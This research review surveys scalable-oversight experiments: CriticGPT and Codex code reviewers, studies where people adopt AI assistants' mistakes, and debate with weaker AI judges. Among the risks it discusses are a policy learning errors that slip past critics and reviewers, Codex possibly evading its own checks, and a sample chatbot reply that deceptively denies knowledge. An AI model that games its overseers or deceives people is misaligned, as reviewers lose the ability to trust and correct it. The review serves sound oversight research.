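RLHF usually has people choose between two answers, and the researchers first tested whether critiques helped with that choice. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the combined choices of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques made a single labeler's choices measurably more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was within the noise. The researchers dropped this test because it needed much more labeling to show an effect. Using the five people's choices as the standard may also have hidden some of the gain, because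 a labeler who caught an error with a critique's help would have been marked wrong if most of the five had missed it.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of code rather than summaries. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes parts of the answer and comments on each. To train it on programs with known bugs, they paid contractors to insert the bugs.

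1. A contractor edits a program that ChatGPT wrote, inserts a subtle bug and describes it as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the program and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks three AI-written critiques of the program alongside their own description of the bug.
4. The researchers fit a reward model to these rankings and train the critic against it with reinforcement learning.
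5. When someone uses the finished critic, a search procedure generates 28 critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + b · (number of passages quoted),

where b controls how strongly the search favors longer critiques.

Because the critic is also trained with RLHF, it could learn to write critiques that only look right. Planted bugs are a partial safeguard, because the contractor who ranks the critiques knows of one real fault and can see which critiques mention it. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated evaluations. But the critic trained mostly on planted bugs learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely planted.

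### Planted bugs and bugs that people had already caught

The reviewers came from the same pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per program. In the assisted condition, the review form already contained CriticGPT's critique when they started. Reviewers often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own.

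CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than people working alone. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews. Some reviewers also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard.

The second test used mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own and a rater had caught during ordinary work. Contractors who didn't know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time. They preferred critiques from a person working with CriticGPT to critiques from a person alone 60% of the time. They also rated whether each critique covered all the serious problems and whether it contained invented faults or nitpicks.

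| | Person alone | CriticGPT alone | Person with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all serious problems | Least often | More often | About as often as CriticGPT alone |
| Contains invented faults or nitpicks | Least often | Most often | In between |

People working with the AI critic produced a more complete list of problems than people working alone. Their list was no more complete than the critic's own, but they removed some of the critic's false complaints.

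The errors that matter most for false acceptance are a model's own mistakes that people overlook, and neither set of bugs represents them. Contractors invented the planted bugs. Raters had already noticed the naturally occurring bugs, which were also easier to catch and less severe than the planted ones.

### "Flawless" answers and contest problems

Two smaller experiments came closer to testing for overlooked errors. In the first, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on many ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the person decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second person rating "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of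 the time.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged. If the critic had flagged one answer in four, downgrading 24% of those would have affected 6% of all the answers. It would still have saved work, since people would have found as many bad answers by rereading a quarter of the answers as by rereading all of them. But some downgrades may have been mistaken, because reviewers could see the critique and may have believed in a fault that the critic had invented.

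The second experiment checked reviewers' verdicts against known correct answers. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Seeing critiques of both solutions didn't significantly help them choose correctly. The researchers had needed to sample ChatGPT many times to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in the failing solutions either. The researchers suspect the critic had too little computation compared with the effort that went into finding the solutions.

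This negative result, reported in an appendix, is closely relevant to training because heavy sampling followed by selection is a mild form of optimization pressure. In this case it produced errors that both people and the critic missed. The critic was an early version that wrote one critique per solution and didn't use the search procedure, so a stronger one might have done better.

### Missed faults and invented faults

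A longer list of possible faults is more likely to include the real one, but also a false one. McAleese and colleagues found this tradeoff throughout their project. Raising b in the search formula made critiques cover more real problems but also added invented faults and nitpicks. Teams of people and CriticGPT struck a better balance between finding real problems and avoiding false ones than CriticGPT alone did at any setting the researchers tried.

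The false-acceptance rate doesn't count correct answers rejected because of invented faults. If a critic objected to every answer and the reviewer always believed it, the rate would be zero, but the reviewer would also reject every correct answer. Rad and colleagues' J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is a better summary for training. Suppose a reviewer working alone accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and with a critic accepts 70% and 20%. The false-acceptance rate has halved, but J is 0.5 in both cases.

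The right balance also depends on what each mistake costs. OpenAI later built a code reviewer for Codex, its programming agent. As Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain, its developers want each comment to be worth the reader's time, which they express as

P(correct) · C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) · C_false alarm.

P is a probability and each C is a cost, either avoided or incurred. A comment is worth showing when the result is positive, which means that

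P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm).

For example, suppose checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes ten more. If a real bug would take 90 minutes to deal with later, the comment is worth showing when it has more than a 20% chance of being right. If the bug would take only 30 minutes, the chance must be above 50%.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta in which reviewers took longer when they saw AI-written patches, because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches by default for reviewers.

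OpenAI chose to let its Codex reviewer miss some bugs so that developers would trust its comments. For the automated checks it uses in training, it instead tolerates false alarms to catch more mistakes. A critic that helps people rate training answers has to both earn their trust and catch mistakes, and nobody has measured which balance would produce the best-trained model. McAleese and colleagues point out that this would take a separate round of RLHF for every setting, which they considered too expensive.

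By late 2026, AI code reviewers could accept very few buggy programs on some tests, but they also rejected many correct ones. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), reviewers that had to explain their verdict and propose a fix accepted only 0.8% of buggy programs but rejected 16% of correct ones. If one program in ten has a bug, they would reject about 10 buggy programs and 14 correct ones out of every 100, so most of their rejections would be wrong. A person could still tell the right rejections from the wrong ones, particularly since the explanations nearly always identified the planted bug when there was one. But the study measured only the AI reviewers, so it doesn't show how well people would do this.

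### Critics since CriticGPT

Professional developers gained little from AI reviews in an experiment with GPT-4. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 people to review small programs with planted bugs and problems of structure or documentation. Reviewers found a median of 50% of the problems, whether they started from scratch or from an AI review that already identified 42% on average. Combining the AI's findings with the half that reviewers found alone would have given about 71% if the two overlapped only by chance. Reviewers who were given the AI review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly stayed with the places it had commented on, though they reported more minor problems.

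In a third condition, the researchers wrote reviews that named every planted problem and presented them as AI-written. Reviewers then usually reported all of the problems, so people could use a complete critique. Reviews took an average of 57 minutes with the complete critique, 56 with GPT-4's and 42 with no critique, but with only 24 reviews per condition, these differences weren't statistically significant.

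Critics have improved considerably since then. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to review 1,000 changes to open-source software that had each introduced a bug, without telling the agents so. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a model five months older.

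About half of these changes had been merged into the software before anyone noticed the bug. The best agent caught 64.2% of those bugs, compared with 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging. The 64.2% figure is more relevant to false acceptance because it covers natural errors that had got past human review, though the sample still leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed. Agents did considerably worse on a company's private code, where recognizing a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. Yang and colleagues didn't count false alarms or test whether developers would have acted on the comments.

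AI critics may help most when they notice different things from people. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 code changes that people had already reviewed. It repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions, and about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. The suggestions concerned code quality in general, so the small overlap doesn't establish that people and ChatGPT miss different serious bugs.

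Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker was right about 88% of the sentences overall, but the researchers focused on the 280 it was least sure of, where it was right only about 60% of the time. People judged these correctly 69.3% of the time without help. Seeing search results and quotations that the AI had selected raised this significantly, to 73.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning or verdict, they no longer did significantly better than without help, partly because they followed the AI when it was wrong.

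The AI's reasoning is the closest of these to a written critique, so this result is a reason not to assume that an explanation helps more than the evidence behind it. However, the result comes from cases where the assistant was weaker than the people it assisted, and a critic that knows more than its readers could be more useful. The benefit of showing evidence also disappeared in a later round, when the raters had more practice and judged better without help.

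Jain and colleagues found a way for people and AI together to outperform the AI alone, which the CriticGPT teams had not done at finding problems. They accepted the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and otherwise used the majority verdict of people with evidence. This raised accuracy across all the sentences from 87.7% to 91.3%.

### Answers from models that never trained against the critic

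In all of these experiments, the answers were fixed before the assisted reviewers saw them. Some errors arose naturally and people planted others, but no model had learned which errors would get past a reviewer with a critic. Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. both proposed training a better model on assisted ratings, but neither group did so.

The planted bugs in the CriticGPT study came closest to this, because contractors had to plant bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. But each contractor made only a few attempts by hand, far fewer than reinforcement learning would make, and tested the bugs only against the critic. A policy in training would also have to get its errors past the reviewer. It could do this wherever the critic and the reviewer miss the same errors, which might include some of the types that CriticGPT learned to leave out.

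McAleese and colleagues say that an ideal evaluation would run RLHF with and without critiques for the human raters and compare the code that the resulting models write. They instead assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data and a better model, though they noted that this might fail because a critic can introduce consistent errors of its own into the ratings. The comparison would show whether the code improved, but the researchers would also need new verdicts on the trained models' wrong programs to learn whether people could still catch the remaining bugs.

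OpenAI's Codex reviewer has brought AI critiques into everyday use, although they go to developers deciding whether to accept code, not to people who rate answers for training. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 external code changes a day. The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to evade its own checks. They have no direct measure of this, so as a proxy they compare how often authors change their code after a comment, which is 46% of the time for code Codex wrote and 53% for code people wrote.

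These figures, which the team finds reassuring, leave out errors that the reviewer misses, because a missed error produces no comment. Whether accepted changes later need a bug fix is more informative, and the team reports that fewer now do. In a separate test on bugs that OpenAI already knew about, the reviewer consistently caught a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of those in code written by Codex.

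## Experiments on whether AI help makes people share the AI's mistakes

An AI critique that exposes a real fault helps a reviewer reject a wrong answer, but when the AI is mistaken, a reviewer who would have been right alone may follow it. Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in 3,957 items from eight datasets. Nine people judged each item, three without help and three with each of two forms of AI help. In all, 416 people made 35,613 judgments.

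Many of the items resemble the work of overseeing an AI system. In some, raters judge whether a chatbot's last message is deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse. In others, they choose which of two replies a user preferred, or answer questions of fact and reasoning. The researchers took the three raters' most common answer as the human verdict and compared it with a reference answer.

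### Candidate answers and subtasks

For one form of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote candidate answers with short rationales. Raters saw the answers in random order and were not told how confident the model was in each. In an earlier experiment, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*) had found that order matters because people fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second is right.

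For the other, Gemini 3 Flash divided each question into subtasks. It answered each subtask several times, used the share of matching answers as its confidence, and left the low-confidence subtasks to the rater. The model then either split the unresolved subtasks further or combined everything into a final response for the rater to review.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. People were right on 62.5% of items alone, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on items that Sonnet got wrong when answering on its own, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers. On items that Gemini got wrong on its own, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. On items that the AI got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtasks.

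The table converts these percentages into counts per 1,000 items.

| Correct human verdicts per 1,000 items | Alone | With candidate answers | Alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI used for comparison | Sonnet | Sonnet | Gemini | Gemini |
| Where the AI was wrong | 127 | 71 | 132 | 80 |
| Where the AI was right | 498 | 546 | 493 | 565 |
| Total | 625 | 617 | 625 | 645 |

With candidate answers, people made 56 fewer corrections of Sonnet's errors and gave 48 more right answers where Sonnet was already right. These changes nearly cancel in the average, but the lost corrections matter much more for oversight. They are errors that neither Sonnet nor the person now catches, while the 48 right answers were already available from Sonnet. Subtasks raised the average by two points, but people still made 52 fewer corrections.

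On a yes-or-no item, a rater who is wrong when the AI is wrong has given the same answer as the AI. If we count all such cases as acceptance, the false-acceptance rate rose from 63% to 79% with candidate answers and from 64% to 78% with subtasks. These rates are rough because some items had more than two possible answers and the unaided raters never saw the AI's answer.

### Opportunity and risk

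Shi and colleagues define two measures of how human and AI errors fit together:

opportunity Ω = P(people right and AI wrong),

risk R = P(people wrong and AI right).

Opportunity (Ω) is the share of items on which switching from the AI's answer to the human's would fix an error, and risk (R) is the share on which it would introduce one. For Sonnet and unaided people, Ω was 12.7% and R was 15.5%.

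An ideal selector would choose the right answer whenever either source had it. It would keep Sonnet's correct answers, 65.3% of the total, and add the 12.7% that only people got right, for an accuracy of 78.0%. Its gain over the better of the two sources is the smaller of Ω and R. With candidate answers, Ω drops to about 7.1% and the selector's accuracy to about 72%. This form of help barely changed average accuracy, but it removed nearly half of the correct answers that people could have added to Sonnet's.

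Ideal selection requires knowing which source is right, and no practical method came close to its accuracy. The researchers tried 260 setups for choosing between human and AI answers, mostly by comparing confidence. Even using the best rule for each setup, chosen in hindsight, the combination averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Selection also didn't undo the damage from candidate answers. On items that Sonnet got wrong, combining it with assisted raters was 7.2 points less accurate than combining it with unaided ones.

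### How people came to agree with a wrong answer

The candidate answers often included the right one. When the model's top-ranked candidate was wrong and another was correct, raters who chose a listed candidate picked the correct one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the preference questions. Both tasks have two options, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Some of these items would have misled people anyway, as unaided verdicts were right on only about 28% and 36% of the items that Sonnet got wrong in these datasets. Since raters couldn't see the ranking, the rationales probably account for most of the remaining drop in accuracy.

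In one case, a chatbot gives an answer that presumes the user is male. When the user then asks what it knows about their gender, the chatbot replies that it has no information. The reference answer is that this reply is deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet favored the candidate answer that the reply was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw the candidates chose it, one of them with complete confidence.

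Subtasks were supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but the model often left few blank. On questions about cultural knowledge, it had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it had filled in all of them. Raters were mostly reviewing a chain of answers that led to the model's conclusion.

AI help could also cause errors that the AI had not made. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a given number of years after those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters saw only its subtasks. Each rater started from a different suggested fact, and they ended up with three different wrong directors.

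### Limits of the comparison

Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and it isn't clear from their records whether they assigned people at random. Also, only 11 people made all the unaided judgments about the household robot, compared with 43 who used subtasks. Differences between the groups may therefore explain part of the change in accuracy. But a weaker group should do worse on every kind of item, whereas here accuracy fell where the AI was wrong and rose where it was right, as it would if people were following the AI.

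The comparison AI could also search the web on two factual datasets, but the assistants could not. On one of these, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, which more than accounts for the fall in the overall average. The pattern was milder on the robot questions, which didn't involve this mismatch. People's accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks, but their accuracy on safe plans rose.

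Each form of help used a different model, so we can't tell from this experiment which form is better. Neither model was trained to find faults, as the critics in the critique experiments were, and no policy was trained against the raters. The results show that some kinds of AI help can spread the AI's errors to people, but they don't measure the effect of a good critic or of training against the raters.

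The earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues found no loss of accuracy. Their raters saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Models may write less persuasive rationales when they are unsure, which could explain why the two experiments' results differ, but neither experiment tested this.

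### Court filings and a more accurate helper

AI help had a clear benefit in an experiment on default judgments, which courts grant to plaintiffs when defendants never respond. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt-collection cases with or without an AI assistant. The students received 80 minutes of training and had up to ten minutes per case to decide whether the filings met seven legal requirements.

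For each requirement, the assistant first extracted relevant quotations and tables from the filings. The software then searched for each one in the original documents and discarded any it couldn't find. The assistant then recommended a verdict, with links to the remaining quotations and tables. For instance, a student checking the date of the last payment saw the sentence that stated it and could open the page.

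With assistance, average accuracy rose by 5.3 points, and students took about a quarter less time per requirement. The reported detection rates imply that unaided students accepted 22 of 89 unmet requirements (25%), while assisted students accepted 14 (16%). But six of the eight extra detections involved the same requirement, that the plaintiff not request more than in the original complaint.

It would be easy to credit the citations, but the assistant was also far more accurate than the models in the previous experiment. Averaged over the seven requirements, it was right 93% of the time by itself, compared with 88% for unaided students and 94% for assisted ones. If a is the helper's accuracy, the overall effect of help is

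change in accuracy = a · (change where the helper is right) + (1 − a) · (change where it is wrong).

Shi and colleagues found that candidate answers raised accuracy by 7.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 16.1 points when the AI was wrong. With those effects, average accuracy rises only if the AI is right more than about 69% of the time. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 93% of the time, their average accuracy would rise by between five and six points, about as much as the students gained. So the students' gain doesn't show that citations made people better at resisting a mistaken AI.

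The direct evidence on whether AI help makes people share the AI's mistakes is modest. Students with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, but Worledge and colleagues still saw a general tendency to follow the assistant on cases that unaided students had judged correctly. Each requirement had only a few such cases.

### Evidence to check and explanations to believe

Experiments that change only the form of the AI's help are a better test of citations. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the same AI either showed only its search results and quotations or also gave its reasoning and verdict. The table compares the changes in people's accuracy, in percentage points, with those from the other two studies.

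| Form of help | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Subtasks (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3, not significant |
| Evidence only (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5, not significant |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | About +15 | Significant fall |

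Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict nearly doubled the benefit when the AI was right, but it also led them to follow the AI when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence gave a smaller benefit when the AI was right and no measurable loss when it was wrong. The quotations behind a wrong verdict can still be accurate, so people could use them to reach a different conclusion. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a short debate, did not significantly change accuracy on items the AI got right or on items it got wrong, perhaps because people ignored both arguments.

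*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast when people checked answers that an AI had extracted from news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI-written explanation. Both the paragraphs and the explanation saved time. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as people with the full article, but those with the explanation missed more errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so its explanations were closer to advocacy than to critique.

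Showing people arguments on more than one side may make them less likely to share the AI's mistakes. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people identify which German law a social media post broke. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against several laws chose the correct one more often than people who saw a single recommendation with a rationale. Candidate answers also give a rater several options, but a short rationale for each may not give the rater much reason to doubt any of them.

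Citations work only when a passage can settle the question and someone reads it. A sentence giving a payment date settles whether the filing contains one, but no quotation can settle in the same way whether a chatbot is being deceptive or which reply a user would prefer. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that subtasks helped people find facts in long texts but did not help them detect deception. The model's subtasks divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none addressed whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously. Few people in earlier studies also inspected the sources behind an AI's answer, as *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes. The court assistant made the quotations easier to check by putting them next to its recommendation.

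### Judging before seeing the AI's view

People may be less likely to accept an AI's mistakes if they commit to an answer first. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos on a five-point scale, then saw an AI's scores and explanations. The researchers had altered 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points, and they analyzed the 26 that an expert could recognize as wrong from the video. The experts agreed less with these scores than with accurate ones, and clearly disagreed with them 44% of the time. They were better at spotting large errors than small ones.

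Yet the experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% after seeing an altered AI score and 17% after seeing an accurate one. Keeping their scores was the right response when the AI was mistaken, but the same reluctance limits how much accurate AI scores can help. On the unaltered items, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The true benefit may be smaller, because Dong and colleagues had no group that scored the videos a second time without AI, and the person who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments.

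Clinicians changed their minds more readily in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026). People with medical training answered licensing-exam questions, read an AI's analysis and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. When the AI was wrong, 10.3% of those who had started with the right answer abandoned it, but 17.4% of those who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one. This experiment also lacked a group that reconsidered without AI, so some participants may have improved just by thinking again.

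Expertise alone is weaker protection against an AI's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

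None of these experiments compared answering first with seeing the AI's view from the start, so the timing might not explain the differences. The radiologists received a category to accept or reject, the clinicians received a written analysis, and the teaching experts were explicitly told to verify rather than copy. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether an initial human judgment works as a safeguard.

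### Whether the helper makes different mistakes

The theory of shared errors predicts that a helper that errs on the same items as the model it checks will tend to endorse that model's wrong answers. Unaided people start with an advantage as checkers because their errors overlap less with a model's. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two sources are right and wrong on exactly the same items, Shi and colleagues found a score of 0.41 between unaided people and the AI models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. People were less accurate overall than Gemini but corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets.

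As models improve, a second AI used as the helper may be more likely to share the first AI's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are more accurate, and when they share a developer or base architecture. It is also hard to prompt a model to make different errors from people. In forecasting tasks, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested prompts asking models to correct for human errors, argue against the obvious view or rely on other information, but the models' errors mostly stayed positively correlated with people's.

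The assistant in the court experiment checked documents filed by debt buyers, not answers from a related model, so the experiment did not test this kind of independence. In RLHF, the policy and the critic may come from the same developer or even the same base model. The critic could then share the error that the evaluator most needs help to see. An accurate quotation would help only if the critic had chosen the passage that reveals that error.

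## Tests of critics helping a weaker AI judge, without training

Many experiments on critics and debate use a weaker AI model as the judge instead of a person, mainly to save time and money. CriticGPT's reviewers took about 50 minutes per program. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal estimate that debates and AI verdicts on 976 programming problems cost about $58 in all, not counting the programs themselves. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made about five million model calls, far more responses than any study could collect from people. Researchers use questions with known answers so they can score every verdict. They pick a judge less capable than the model it judges, to imitate people supervising an AI that is better at the task than they are.

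A weaker AI judge may be a poor stand-in for a human one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues showed people and AI judges debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance. These two models already knew most of the answers and had less to gain, which may explain part of the difference between people and AI judges. In their 2026 study of debate as a training method, Kenton and colleagues add that an AI judge usually has a similar architecture and training data to the model it judges. People overseeing a much stronger AI could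 make quite different mistakes from those of an AI judge.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Early tests of debate used QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate the answers for one or two turns, but the debates did not significantly help human judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the passage from the judge but not from the debaters. Debate helped the judge when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

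In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that AI debaters helped judges in this setting. Each debater defended one of two answers, and a tool marked which of its quotations were genuine. In a comparison format called consultancy, the judge questioned a single model assigned to defend either the right or the wrong answer. AI judges were right 48% of the time alone, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. Human judges were right 60%, 78% and 88% of the time under the same three conditions.

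The researchers also generated several versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. The judge's accuracy fell as a lone consultant became more persuasive. With debaters it rose, because selection improved arguments for the right answer more than arguments for the wrong one. This is encouraging evidence that an opponent can change the effect of optimizing for approval, but the selection was mild and affected only the arguments. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was also access to the story, and genuine quotations could make up for much of that. If the debaters were instead better at reasoning, the judge could have all the evidence and still miss the mistake.

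Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore included mathematics, coding, logic and science questions where judge and debaters saw the same material. On these questions, debate gave little or no improvement over the judge answering alone. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. It is more useful to compare the two methods when the model chooses which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but it also accepted somewhat fewer right ones.

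Letting models choose which answer to defend also matters because a debater assigned a wrong answer may be easier to beat than one that believes it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held on moral and other subjective questions.

### A critic that is free to agree

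Elasky and Nakasako first tried debates with freely chosen positions in February 2026. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In one condition, two models each wrote a program and argued about the two programs. The judge accepted 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 30% when it saw the programs without arguments.

They initially blamed credulous judges, but in a later paper they blamed the benchmark, because many of its problems had ambiguous instructions or faulty tests. In one problem, the program had to produce a series covering every day in a range, including both ends. January 1 to January 10 should therefore give ten entries, but the test counted nine as correct, so a judge who accepted a program that gave ten was marked wrong. Faulty tests can't explain everything, because debate also trailed consultancy in some conditions on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles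 with exact answers.

The May 2026 study used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 and programming problems with better tests. Each puzzle requires inferring a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applying it to a new grid. A stronger model, the proposer, writes an answer. It then either defends the answer alone or faces a critic, which is the same model in a different role and may agree or disagree. In both cases, the weaker judge sees the problem and the answer but can't run the programs.

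The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers. For correct answers,

F1 = 2 · correct accepted / (2 · correct accepted + wrong accepted + correct rejected),

and for wrong answers,

F1 = 2 · wrong rejected / (2 · wrong rejected + wrong accepted + correct rejected).

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores on correct and wrong answers. If 60% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.375, because its F1 on wrong answers is zero.

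| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with critic, in points | False acceptance, proposer alone | False acceptance, with critic | Wrong answers the critic endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 61% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 49% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 70% | 47% | 51% |
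| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, not significant | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 38% | 43% | 37% |

The paper reports that in the three pairings where the critic helped, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all verdicts. The table shows the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, which fell by 23 to 28 points. These rates come from dividing the paper's figures by the share of answers that were wrong. They are approximate because the runs with and without a critic didn't always cover the same answers. The puzzle rates also rest on few cases. The Gemini judge accepted 22 wrong grids without the critic and 10 with it.

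In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted about as many wrong answers as the critic endorsed. When Opus 4.6 was the critic, it approved roughly half of its own wrong grids, and the judge accepted a similar share. The theory of shared errors predicts this result when one model both writes and criticizes the answer.

The proposer's defense also makes the critic look better by comparison, because hearing only the proposer's side can push a judge toward accepting the answer. In a second comparison, the judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's opening assessment.

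| Change when the critic's opening is added to the bare answer, in points | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | −35.0 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | −20.5 | +12.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +8.5 | +33.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +4.5 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | +3.4 |

For Opus, the critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from rejecting correct grids that it couldn't work out for itself. The judge became more accurate overall but caught slightly fewer wrong answers. Critics therefore reduced false acceptances, compared with an unaided judge, in only two of the five pairings.

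### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarizing it.

Models were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, but the critic still failed to help in two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge, so it had nothing to add. The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model that had played proposer and critic. The benefit of debate over the proposer's defense shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge did much better than the old one without the critic and about as well with it.

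To study the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read judges' explanations and classify how they reached their verdicts. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time, depending on the format. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%. The smallest Qwen judge also checked less. Judges in the successful pairings checked at least 91% of the time with a critic. No person has verified Claude's classifications, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for a modest error rate to explain.

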